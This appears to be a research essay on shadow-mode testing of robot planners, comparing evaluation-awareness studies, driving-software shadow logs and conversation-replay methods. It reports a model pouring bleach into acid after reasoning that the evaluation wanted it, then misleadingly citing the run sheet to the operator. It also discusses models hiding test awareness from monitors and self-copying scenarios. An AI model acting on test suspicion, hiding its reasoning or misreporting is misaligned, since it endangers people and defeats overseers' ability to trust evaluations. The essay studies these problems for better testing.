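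This agreement shows that the rates don't depend much on one classifier or one wording. But the labels could not have revealed a planner that doubted its connection to the robot, because a statement that the arm was not responding to commands would not have qualified as suspicion of a test.

*Trilemma* (2026), which studies software agents in a simulated workplace, uses a broader definition. One of its judge models also counts reasoning that treats the environment as a mechanism, such as a simulated clock or an event system that wakes the agent. Anyone reading shadow-test traces would need a similar category for reasoning about commands that seem to have no effect.

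### Whether suspicion changed what the models did

DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. But these figures combine all six settings, and DeepSeek was both most suspicious and safest when it answered questions in chat. A rough calculation from Alt's tables shows that even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, the mix of settings alone would have produced unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without. The mix accounts for roughly two thirds of DeepSeek's gap and, by the same calculation, all of Qwen3.8-27B's smaller gap. Suspicion itself therefore probably had at most a modest effect.

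DeepSeek's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have given it a reason to go ahead when it poured bleach into acid. It noted that the mixture would release chlorine gas and decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. It then called the environment a simulated evaluation and considered that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It weighed this against the operator's explicit instruction and added that "the eval probably wants the pour done". Afterwards it told the operator that the run sheet had specified exactly this.

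Neither the command nor the report to the operator mentioned a test. Testers who logged only the planner's commands would have recorded an ordinary unsafe pour and missed this part of the explanation.

### Suspicion caused by the task and by the surroundings

A model may suspect a test because of what someone has asked it to do or because of how its surroundings respond. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to separate these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They studied coding assistants, not robots, in scenarios that gave the assistant a chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company. A second language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls.

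To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, summarised what each person had wanted done, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. Models then compared a real transcript with a simulated one and chose which came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at picking out the sabotage scenarios, although these ran in the same simulated environment. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the task.

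Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many models mentioned the possibility once and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a single remark in a trace doesn't show that a model firmly believed it was being tested.

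One argument is that suspicion caused by the task damages an evaluation less if the model would do the same tasks in service, because it would be just as suspicious there. A shadow test in a real kitchen largely meets this condition, except that the surroundings don't respond to the planner's orders as they would in service.

SayDo pairs each hazardous task with a harmless version that has the same instruction and nearly the same scene, so the two causes can be compared. With the simulated arm, DeepSeek suspected a test in 32 of 110 hazardous episodes and 15 of 110 harmless ones, so the hazard probably contributed to its suspicion. When Alt asked it in chat about an imaginary robot, it suspected a test in 67 of 110 hazardous episodes and 88 of 110 harmless ones, so the question-and-answer format was probably a stronger cue than the hazard in that setting.

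The clues most like those of shadow mode come from a simulated moon base. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, a study of security attacks, Habdank (2026) put language models in charge of the base's life-support equipment. In early trials, before any attack, some agents realised that they were in a simulation. The readings were all zero at the start because the equipment had not yet run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Agents also noticed that two readings taken during one shift had the same timestamp.

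These agents noticed that their surroundings were static and concluded that their world was simulated. A planner in shadow mode with a motionless robot would have to reason in a similar way, but to a different conclusion, that a real machine was not receiving its orders. It would also have weaker evidence, because in a real kitchen the clock would advance, the light would change and people would walk past, so only the robot would appear frozen.

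### Why SayDo gave its models little reason to doubt their commands

Alt's models never received their own earlier reasoning. A model that suspected something on its third command had no record of it when choosing the fourth, unless it had also told the operator. The traces therefore can't show whether suspicion would grow over a long task in a planner that keeps its earlier reasoning.

The laboratory prompt also told the models that each tool call "runs to completion" before its result comes back, that a failed call leaves the bench unchanged, and that they should stop and report if the same call failed twice. A model that believed this prompt could explain an unchanged scene as a failed call, and it would stop before repeated failures could lead it to look for another explanation. In the closed-loop settings, 72 of the 194 harmless tasks that the models left unfinished included a failed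 command.

Some reported successes were also partly false. In 398 of the 3,800 closed-loop episodes, the simulated arm could not put an object down properly, for example because the motion software found no path that would keep a tall vessel upright. The test software then placed the object itself, upright and in the right spot, and reported to the model that its command had succeeded.

Alt reports no trace in which a model mentioned this, and the paper's example episodes leave out the reasoning. All the episodes are public, so other researchers could search the traces if the files include them.

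It would not be surprising if no model had noticed, because the camera frames arrived only after each command had ended, when the object was already where the model had ordered it to go. A shadow-mode planner is in the same position when the teleoperator happens to pick up the mug specified in the plan.

### What models write when orders keep failing

Long runs of failure are harder for a planner to explain. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a robot vacuum with a camera and a laser scanner. The work was done at Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI systems in real workplaces. The models chose actions such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph or returning to the charger. During early development, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was running the robot, the battery ran low and the charging dock malfunctioned. The model kept receiving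 the same request to dock the robot again.

The model's first replies were sensible. It reported that the docking command had timed out and suggested that the dock might be out of the sensors' view or that the low battery might be interfering. After the second failure, it recommended that a person look for obstacles and check the dock's power. At what it counted as loop 21, it wrote a mock crash report, followed by a therapy session for the robot, reviews of a play about docking and a song for a musical.

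In loop 22, the model lists joke questions, including "Are failed docking attempts just a simulation?" and whether the battery percentage exists when nobody observes it. These questions are the closest the published excerpt comes to a doubt about whether the model's commands were real, but the model did not treat that doubt as a hypothesis or try to test it. The model also wrote in its song that every reading stays the same, but drew no conclusion from this.

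Unlike the models in SayDo, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could apparently see its earlier replies, since it numbered its attempts up to 25. Seeing many failed attempts was therefore not enough to make it conclude that its orders had no effect. That conclusion would have been wrong, because the robot had received the command and the fault was in the dock. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

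The finished benchmark sorts the failures of all six tested models into five groups, based on a reading of their reasoning traces: using tools, spatial reasoning, social understanding, interpreting images and making small movements. None of these groups covers doubts about whether the robot was obeying. When Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while looking for a package, it blamed its own sense of direction, writing that it was lost and should return to base.

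More recent models also tend to blame the execution of a task. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested whether models could learn the rule behind a robot task from demonstrations. In one run, GPT-6 Astra tried to load four blocks into a box, but the first block did not settle into place. The model repeatedly tried to grasp the block again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs and declared the task done in the other 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs, after misjudging the final state in the camera images.

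Models that blame the execution for a failure are usually right. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models control a simulated robot by writing programs, 305 of GPT-6 Astra's 2,055 robot actions (14.8%, or about four per attempt) did not finish. The motion planner rejected 187 of them, and another 110 stalled. Across all models and set-ups, the simulation did not advance during about 31% of unfinished actions, so nothing in the scene could have changed.

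### The missing trace

Two searches of research papers from 2026 found no robot planner that concluded, in its reasoning or its reports, that the robot was not carrying out its orders. The searches did not cover news sites, forums or company blogs, which could contain an example.

The absence is weak evidence that planners can't reach this conclusion, because researchers have rarely put them in a situation where it would be correct. In SayDo, Butter-Bench and *ICLWorld*, the robot received the models' commands and tried to carry them out, so a model that reported a dead connection after a few failures would have been wrong. The experiments with the Lockbox and RoboQuest puzzles also used working robots, and researchers did not look for such doubts in their published analyses.

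Six episodes from Habdank's moon base may offer a better test. The simulation clock never advanced in them, so presumably none of the agents' orders could have had a physical effect. The study excluded these episodes from its analysis and does not describe what the agents wrote in them. Their traces are public, along with those of the other episodes in the set of 720, so other researchers could check how the agents interpreted the lack of response.

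### Whether a silent trace means that the planner noticed nothing

Even if someone ran a shadow test and found no such remark, the planner might have reached the conclusion without writing it down. Alt cites earlier research which found that reasoning traces do not always reflect a model's actual reasoning, and Kraishan's software agents sometimes changed course after a fault without reporting the fault.

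In the moon base tests, agents mentioned simulation far more often in their reasoning traces than in their written reports, so testers who read only the reports would have thought the problem was solved. Habdank removed the clues that agents had mentioned, for instance by running the plant for 24 hours before an agent took over and by making the clock advance with each tool call. After that, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in the written reports of only three of 672 episodes, and no agent claimed to be in one. But in reasoning traces from the first six shifts, before any attack, Grok 4.7 used such words in 54 of 72 episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 25 of 74, and GPT-6 Astra in 1 of 33.

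Keyword counts like these can also be too high, since an agent may use the word "simulation" when it reasons about a model of the plant. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched the outputs of software agents for similar words, and a manual check showed that most matches were ordinary talk about the task, such as mentions of simulated services or of people evaluating a report. The study also points out that any awareness in encrypted reasoning remains unobserved. In the UK case study, GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues also had no access to its reasoning.

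Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use. For every model tested, the best probe scored a random evaluation prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet in more than 93.9% of outputs, the models gave no verbal sign of recognising an evaluation.

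This result shows that a model can hold information relevant to whether it is being tested while writing nothing about it. It doesn't prove that the models believed they were being tested, because a probe can pick up a difference between two kinds of prompt that the model never uses in its decisions.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to build a model that adds a prearranged marker to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never mentions the evaluation in words. The marker has no prior connection with testing, so a classifier that searches the text for signs of suspicion would find nothing. Because the researchers build in this behaviour on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary models do the same, but it gives them a known case for testing detection methods.

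A trace that doesn't mention failed orders is stronger evidence that the planner hasn't noticed the failure if planners usually write down such failures when they notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a planner has noticed its orders are not being carried out. If a planner that had noticed would mention it 95% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would mention it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

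Many silent traces would be stronger evidence than one. If a planner noticed the problem in every shadow run and had an independent 20% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of ten silent traces in a row would be about 11%. But if a model never writes down this kind of conclusion, or its developer doesn't release its reasoning, testers would learn no more from a thousand silent traces than from one.

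## What shadow runs and replayed histories have shown in driving and software

Tesla has run driving software in shadow mode since about 2016, and OpenAI has more recently tested language models similarly by having them continue real conversations. These precedents are useful because the planner's commands took effect in nearly all the robot experiments described so far. Driving research shows that software can agree closely with a human driver and still drive badly. The language-model work suggests that models rarely suspect a test when continuing a real history, at least if the test ends after one response.

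### What Tesla logs and what outsiders can check

Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that new Tesla cars in shadow mode would log when Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, would have acted, so that this could be compared with the real drive. Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016) says the aim was to find false positives and false negatives. For example, the data might show whether Autopilot would have prevented a crash.

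Tesla said in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles that it compared the features it was testing with both its existing Autopilot and what drivers did (quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, 2018, *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode*). It wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its technology this way, which gave it data from billions of miles of driving.

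An outsider can't tell from this how good the software was, because the quoted passages give no rate of agreement and no count of false alarms. California's programme for testing autonomous vehicles didn't provide this information either. Its participants report disengagements, which occur when an autonomous system hands back control or a person takes over. Software that never controls a car can't produce any, and Tesla had none to report that year because it had driven no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads.

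Electrek reported that a team at MIT had estimated Tesla's total at over 1.2 billion miles on Autopilot, and more than twice that with shadow mode included. These totals don't show how often the software and the driver disagreed, or which of them was right.

### A left turn that never happened

Suppose a car in shadow mode reaches a junction. The software would turn left, but the driver goes straight on. The log can record one clear disagreement, and the comparison is fair because the software and the driver have faced the same road up to this point.

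Two seconds later, the cameras show the road beyond the junction. If the software had been driving, they would show the street to the left, perhaps with a cyclist in it. The log contains nothing from that street, so it can't be used to check whether the software would have detected the cyclist. The software may agree with the driver for the next ten miles, but every input after the junction depends on the driver's choices, so this only shows how the software responds to situations the driver created.

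An engineer can't tell from the log alone who was right at the junction either. Even if the left turn would have crossed the path of a lorry, the cameras may show the lorry passing harmlessly. To judge the turn, the engineer has to estimate what the car and the lorry would have done, including whether the lorry's driver might have braked. Judging whether Autopilot would have prevented a crash requires the same kind of estimate.

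Even if the software agrees with the driver on most decisions, a drive can soon include a choice that the software would not have made. Suppose it agrees on 95% of decisions, independently each time. Within 20 decisions, it would disagree at least once in about 64% of drives, although the log would still show 95% agreement overall.

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, describes a related problem in software that learns from recordings of human drivers. Once the software is in control, its actions change what it observes next, so a small mistake can take it into situations its training data did not cover, where it is likely to make larger mistakes.

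A simulator can avoid this gap because it can respond to the software's choices. According to KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has described neural simulation as central to the company's approach.

### How well agreement with a recording predicts driving

Researchers can measure the gap by scoring the same driving models on recorded inputs (open-loop) and while they control a simulated car (closed-loop). If open-loop tests were a good substitute for closed-loop tests, both would rank the models in nearly the same order.

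Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They compared each model's average squared steering error on recorded expert driving with its success at reaching destinations in a town it had not seen in training. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation between error and success was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Steering error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success among these models.

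Two of these models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The model that crashed had made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. The model with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

The choice of recordings mattered as much as the scoring method. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings in which they disturbed the expert's steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. It reached 0.77 with views from two side cameras as well as the front one. Both changes tested the models on views that a perfectly driven car would not have had, and which are rare in a recording of one competent driver.

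Later work found that even improved measures could fail on harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. Their driving score multiplied the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had designed to ignore minor steering errors reached correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 on these routes, down from about 0.65 in the earlier experiment.

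Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. The weighting raised the correlation to 0.69. They also tried the method on small remote-controlled vehicles in the real world. It usually did well there, but on longer routes an unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

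Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results for seven recent systems to compare the distance between the planned and recorded paths with the driving score in simulation. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation between distance and driving score was −0.36. It should be negative if smaller errors go with better driving, but with so few systems the result could easily be due to chance.

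A different open-loop test, NAVSIM, matched the driving score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It calculates where the planned path would take the car over four seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its score covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, so a plan can score well without matching the human driver's.

The clearest exception was a system called SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where its caution lost it points for driving too slowly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest, only as a candidate explanation, that small delays grow over a long route because a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. They also note that a recorded driver can't brake when the tested car cuts in. The sample was small, with only eight systems,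 and these had different sensors and training data.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop testing without a full simulation. The software generates extra views for positions, headings and speeds the car might have reached, and gives most weight to those closest to the tested system's likely path. The resulting scores accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best existing open-loop method.

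Open-loop tests can also give high scores to software that ignores its surroundings. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple model that predicts the car's path without detecting other road users. Wang, Jiang and colleagues recount that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best systems on a popular open-loop benchmark. Most driving is uneventful, so predicting that the human driver will continue as before is usually accurate.

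A robot planner in shadow mode could reach a high rate of agreement with the teleoperator in a similar way. If it has a record of what the teleoperator has been doing, it can often guess the next step from that pattern. Its agreement would then be weak evidence that it could clear the counter itself.

### Continuing real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that avoids much of this problem by stopping early. The researchers take a real ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying details, choose one of the user's messages and delete everything after it, leaving a prefix. A new model then writes the next response, and another model checks that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools.

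The user never sees the new response, so they can't react to it. In a longer test, the user's next recorded message might reply to something the new model never wrote. A test of a single response ends before the recorded conversation and the new one can diverge. Even then, a different model may have written the earlier replies in the prefix.

This inherited history caused less trouble than the researchers expected. They tested GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations and from those of GPT-5.2, and compared the results with GPT-5.4's behaviour after release. Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual forecast, about a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was wrong by a factor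 of 21.

When the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation. A monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and another monitor searched for "metagaming", reasoning about how the model was being overseen. The table gives the rates. The middle column is an upper limit calculated from the finding that each rate was at most 2.6 times the rate in real use.

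| Measure | Real use | Continued conversations, at most | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | about 14% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that its alignment is being evaluated | 0.018% | about 0.05% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | about 0.3% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional evaluations included coding problems, mathematics questions and tests of whether a model would scheme. The copy of GPT-5.2 often recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Continued conversations have few such signs because real users wrote the messages. A shadow test in a working kitchen would also have few, since the tasks and the room would be real. The robot planners in SayDo worked on invented tasks and sometimes suspected a test.

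The low rates in the middle column were measured while GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had originally taken part in, so the user's messages responded to its own earlier replies. The rates therefore don't show whether a model would notice a history in which its own actions had been ignored.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method using public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they updated the method after the model's release. Tesla's published statements about shadow mode contain no comparable forecast that outsiders could check.

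### Where the tool results came from

Coding assistants are a better guide to robots than chat is, because most chat replies don't change anything outside the conversation. Coding assistants read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and each result affects what they do next. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model given access to live systems during a test could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

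They studied this problem separately, with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding assistant, Codex. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, and another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the results of its tool calls. This simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result if GPT-5.5 made the same call
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands
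- a collection of earlier tool calls and their results
- access to network services for reading only

To test the results, the researchers gave another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds to pass this test, while also improving the model that judged it.

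The original session helped less when GPT-5.5 took a very different path from GPT-5.4, because there was no recorded result for what GPT-5.5 did. The left turn raised the same problem. With code, however, the simulator can often run the new command in a copy of the files and return the real result. The copy keeps any changes, so the next command runs on the updated files. Nobody can copy a kitchen this way, with the same mug on the same counter for the planner's arm to pick up.

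### Putting the model inside its usual software

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an invented scenario instead of a real history. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, as in Souly and colleagues' tests of coding assistants. The auditor's task is to elicit misbehaviour from the model under test.

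The researchers tried two ways to make such scenarios more convincing. In "critique refinement", the auditor drafts several versions of each action, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and chooses the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, the software that normally surrounds a coding assistant, so the model receives its usual instructions, tool descriptions and reminders. DISH intercepts the messages between the harness and the model, so the auditor still controls what the model sees.

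To score realism, a copy of the tested model was shown one audit and one real session and asked which seemed more realistic. If it couldn't tell the difference, it would choose the audit about half the time. On coding tasks, DISH raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit from 9% to 21%. For the other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rate with DISH was only 2 to 3%. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model, but GPT-5.5 still chose the audit just 9% of the time.

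With DISH, models also made unprompted remarks about tests roughly as often as before. Adding critique refinement reduced these remarks, most for Claude Opus 4.7, whose average score for them fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may therefore stop mentioning a test even though a copy of it can still usually identify the test when asked.

Many of the scenarios offered the model unusual temptations, such as a chance to copy itself elsewhere, so the task itself could have revealed that they were staged. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions from their opening messages. Even in these sessions, neither method alone brought the rate to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8.

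These figures are much lower than the 49.5% from the Codex sessions, but the tests differed. Williams and colleagues compared only the last part of a session, after a shared, real beginning, while Ahlqvist and colleagues compared whole sessions. Still, the contrast suggests that familiar software adds less realism than a real history and real results do. A robot planner in shadow mode would normally have its usual software and a real room, but the results would not depend on its orders.

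### What carries over to a robot

A text prefix is a complete record of what the model received. Testers can replay it exactly, as often as they like, and the conversation doesn't change while the model answers. They could test a robot planner the same way, by giving it recorded frames and orders up to a chosen moment and collecting only its next order. If the robot had carried out its planner's orders during the recording, the frames would match those orders.

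A live shadow run can't pause the room in this way. While the planner is choosing between the mug and the sponge, the teleoperator may already have picked up the sponge. The next frame then shows the result of the teleoperator's choice, and often the movement itself. A robot's camera may show a person's hand on the arm, whereas in a conversation the model sees only text that it could have written itself.

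When actual events diverge from the planned ones, they can converge again more easily in a kitchen than on a road. A car that should have turned left may never return to that street. In a kitchen, a planner might order the mug moved first and the sponge second, while the teleoperator moves them in the opposite order. Half a minute later, the counter looks the same either way. The rest of the test would then be almost as good as before for a planner without memory, but a planner that keeps its orders would still have a record of two results that did not match them.

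Differences in memory also explain why driving research offers little guidance on whether a planner would notice that its plans were not being carried out. The networks that Codevilla and colleagues trained received the current image, the car's speed and a navigation command. They had no record of their previous steering, so they could not have detected that the car had not followed it. Their scores still suffered from the separation of histories. A language-model planner with a record of its orders faces the same problem, but it also has the information it would need to discover that the robot isn't following them.

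## How a shadow test could keep the planner from noticing

Testers could keep a planner from noticing that nobody is carrying out its orders by leaving its earlier orders out of the prompt, ending the run before a mismatch can build up, generating images of what its orders would have done, or changing the status messages it receives. They could instead tell the planner that nobody is carrying out its orders, or give up shadow mode and let the robot obey under supervision.

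The table compares seven set-ups by the three conclusions a planner might draw. A conclusion counts as blocked if shadow mode itself gives the planner no evidence for it. In any set-up, clues in the prompt or the room, such as an engineer discussing the test near the microphone, can still provide that evidence. Altered messages have two rows because false reports of success and false reports of a fault have different effects.

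| Set-up | "The step failed" | "Orders have no effect" | "This is a test" | Anything false? | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No | Tried with chat and coding models, proposed for robots |
| No memory between calls | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No | Tried on working robots, proposed for shadow tests |
| Ending at the first difference | Blocked, except for real fumbles | Blocked | Blocked | No false statement, but a false impression | Proposed |
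| Generated consequences | Blocked, except for generated failures | Blocked | Open, because images may look wrong | Yes, unless the planner knows the images are generated | Tried for testing policies and checking plans, proposed for shadow tests |
| False success message | Blocked only without new images | Blocked only without new images | Open | Yes | Exists in published example code |
| False fault message | Open | Open, with a false cause | Blocked while the planner believes the message | Yes | Tried on a robot outside shadow mode |
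| Openly advising | Does not arise | The planner already knows | Open | No | Proposed |
| Supervised real execution | True when it occurs | Blocked, because it is false | Open if the scene looks staged | No | Common practice |

### Leaving the planner's own orders out of view

In an ordinary shadow run, the planner's previous order stays in its prompt, so the planner could notice that the robot did something else. For example, the prompt might still contain "pick up the mug" when the next frame shows the arm wiping the counter. Software can prevent this by rebuilding the prompt before every call. The new prompt lists the steps the robot actually completed, with the frame after each one, and asks only for the next step. If the teleoperator wiped the counter, the history contains "wipe the counter" and an image of a clean counter. The software logs the planner's answer, "pick up the mug", but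 leaves it out of later prompts.

Williams and colleagues used the same method when they had new models add a single response to real conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They also found that auditing single responses before GPT-5.1's release would have revealed its habit of using the browser as a calculator. Testing one decision at a time can therefore reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, at least if it is fairly common.

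The prompt can stay truthful if it calls the history "steps completed so far" rather than "your earlier orders". To put the teleoperator's steps into words, the teleoperator could announce each one, or a second model could label the video, though such models make errors. Fumbled grasps should stay in the history, because without them the planner would see a more successful record than any working robot has.

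A simpler option is to give the planner no memory, so that each call contains only the task and the current frame. This doesn't require putting anything false in the prompt. If the arm stands still, the planner gives the same order for the mug on each call, with no record of having given it before, and the log repeats one decision. If a teleoperator is clearing the counter, each call produces a new decision.

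A shadow test without memory is fair only if the planner will also work without memory in service. Some planners in the sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues did much worse when they couldn't see their earlier plan, so the test would make such a planner look much worse than it is. The planner would also lose track of anything out of sight, such as a mug that the teleoperator had put in the dishwasher.

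Both set-ups remove the long-run behaviour that a field test is supposed to reveal, such as drifting from the task after an hour or continuing to build on an early mistake. Ordinary shadow mode doesn't show this behaviour reliably either, because the planner never encounters the results of its own choices.

Testers can recover part of what is missing by asking for one decision at a time, late in a long recording, when the planner has an hour of real history to work from. This shows how the planner handles a long record, but not whether its own decisions would have led to the same situation. Rare failures also remain hard to find. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and a kitchen test would include far fewer decisions than that.

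### Ending the run at the first difference

A third option lets the planner keep its own orders for as long as they match what the robot does. If the planner orders "pick up the mug" and the teleoperator also goes for the mug, the run continues. If the planner then orders "put the mug in the sink" but the teleoperator puts it in the dishwasher, the software logs the order and ends the run. The planner therefore gave every order in the log before it could have seen a difference between its orders and the robot's actions.

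The test should compare the chosen steps, not their results. If the teleoperator reaches for the mug and drops it, the run should continue, because a working robot also drops mugs. Ending the run after every fumble would show the planner only successes, which is itself unusual. Keeping q, the rate at which the results the planner ordered appear, close to the robot's normal success rate avoids this.

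Runs would often be short. If the planner and the teleoperator choose the same step 70% of the time, independently at each step, an average run contains about 3.3 orders, and only about 3% of runs last ten steps without a disagreement. At 90% agreement, the average is ten orders, and about 35% of runs last ten steps. Long runs would also come mostly from situations in which the planner behaves like the teleoperator, so a tester who studied only long runs would learn little about the planner's more unusual choices.

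Testers can reduce this bias by starting a new run from the scene the teleoperator has just created, with a truthful list of completed steps as its history. This would let them collect decisions from the whole task, including the parts after a disagreement. The software must also recognise the disagreement before it calls the planner again. If it mistakes a sponge for a mug, the planner sees one mismatch and will probably conclude that a grasp failed.

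No message in this set-up is false, but the planner is likely to infer from the matching results that the robot is obeying it. Whether that counts as deception depends on how strict a rule the testers choose. The open notice described below would remove the problem.

### Showing the planner what its order would have done

A shadow test can close the loop again by generating the consequences of the planner's orders, taking only the starting scene from the real kitchen. When the planner orders "pick up the mug", the software passes the order to a low-level policy that acts in a simulator or a world model (a learned model that predicts what the cameras will show after given robot movements). The planner then receives a generated image of the mug in the gripper or of a failed grasp.

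Most evidence on how well this works comes from tests of low-level policies, because researchers want to compare policies without running each one on a robot. The world model in an early example, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), reproduced arm movements closely but was less accurate about how objects respond to the arm. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind checked a video generator against more than 1,600 real trials. The generator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

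Other world models err in the opposite direction, making tasks easier than they are in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both models it compared, although it used only five real runs for each policy and task. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, with large discrepancies when a model showed successes that did not happen. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted rates don't always match real ones but still help to rank policies.

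*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, a correlation of 0.983 for six policies on 90 matched sessions. But the world model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policy did not have to react to generated frames. In a shadow test, the policy would have to react to them, and an error in one frame could change its next movement.

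A tester also needs to simulate failures correctly. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe world models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. Their own model produced implausible interactions in 48% of 160 test cases, and further training reduced this to 6%. Human annotators judged whether the videos were plausible, not whether a real robot would have had the same result.

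Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, made that comparison on a real arm that picked up a cup and put it down. They gave world models 30 sets of movements that had failed on the arm. A model trained further on successful demonstrations predicted something closer to a success in 27 of the 30 cases. Two versions whose training included failed attempts did so in 10 and 12. In a separate simulated test, the same kind of training also raised the share of successful attempts that a model rated as failures, from 31% to 38%.

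If a world model turns most missed grasps into successes, the planner's orders nearly always appear to work, so the planner has no reason to think that they aren't being carried out. But the tester also doesn't learn how the planner would recover after failing to grasp a mug.

A world model can even predict the right success rate for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against a conventional simulator and a humanoid robot. In one example, the policy drops a cloth in the reference run but reaches for the basket in the generated one. On one set of simulated tasks, the models' estimates of how often planning and execution failures occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. The models also usually understated how much a small change in the scene would affect success. A tester who relied on such a model could blame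 the planner for a mistake the arm would have made, or the reverse.

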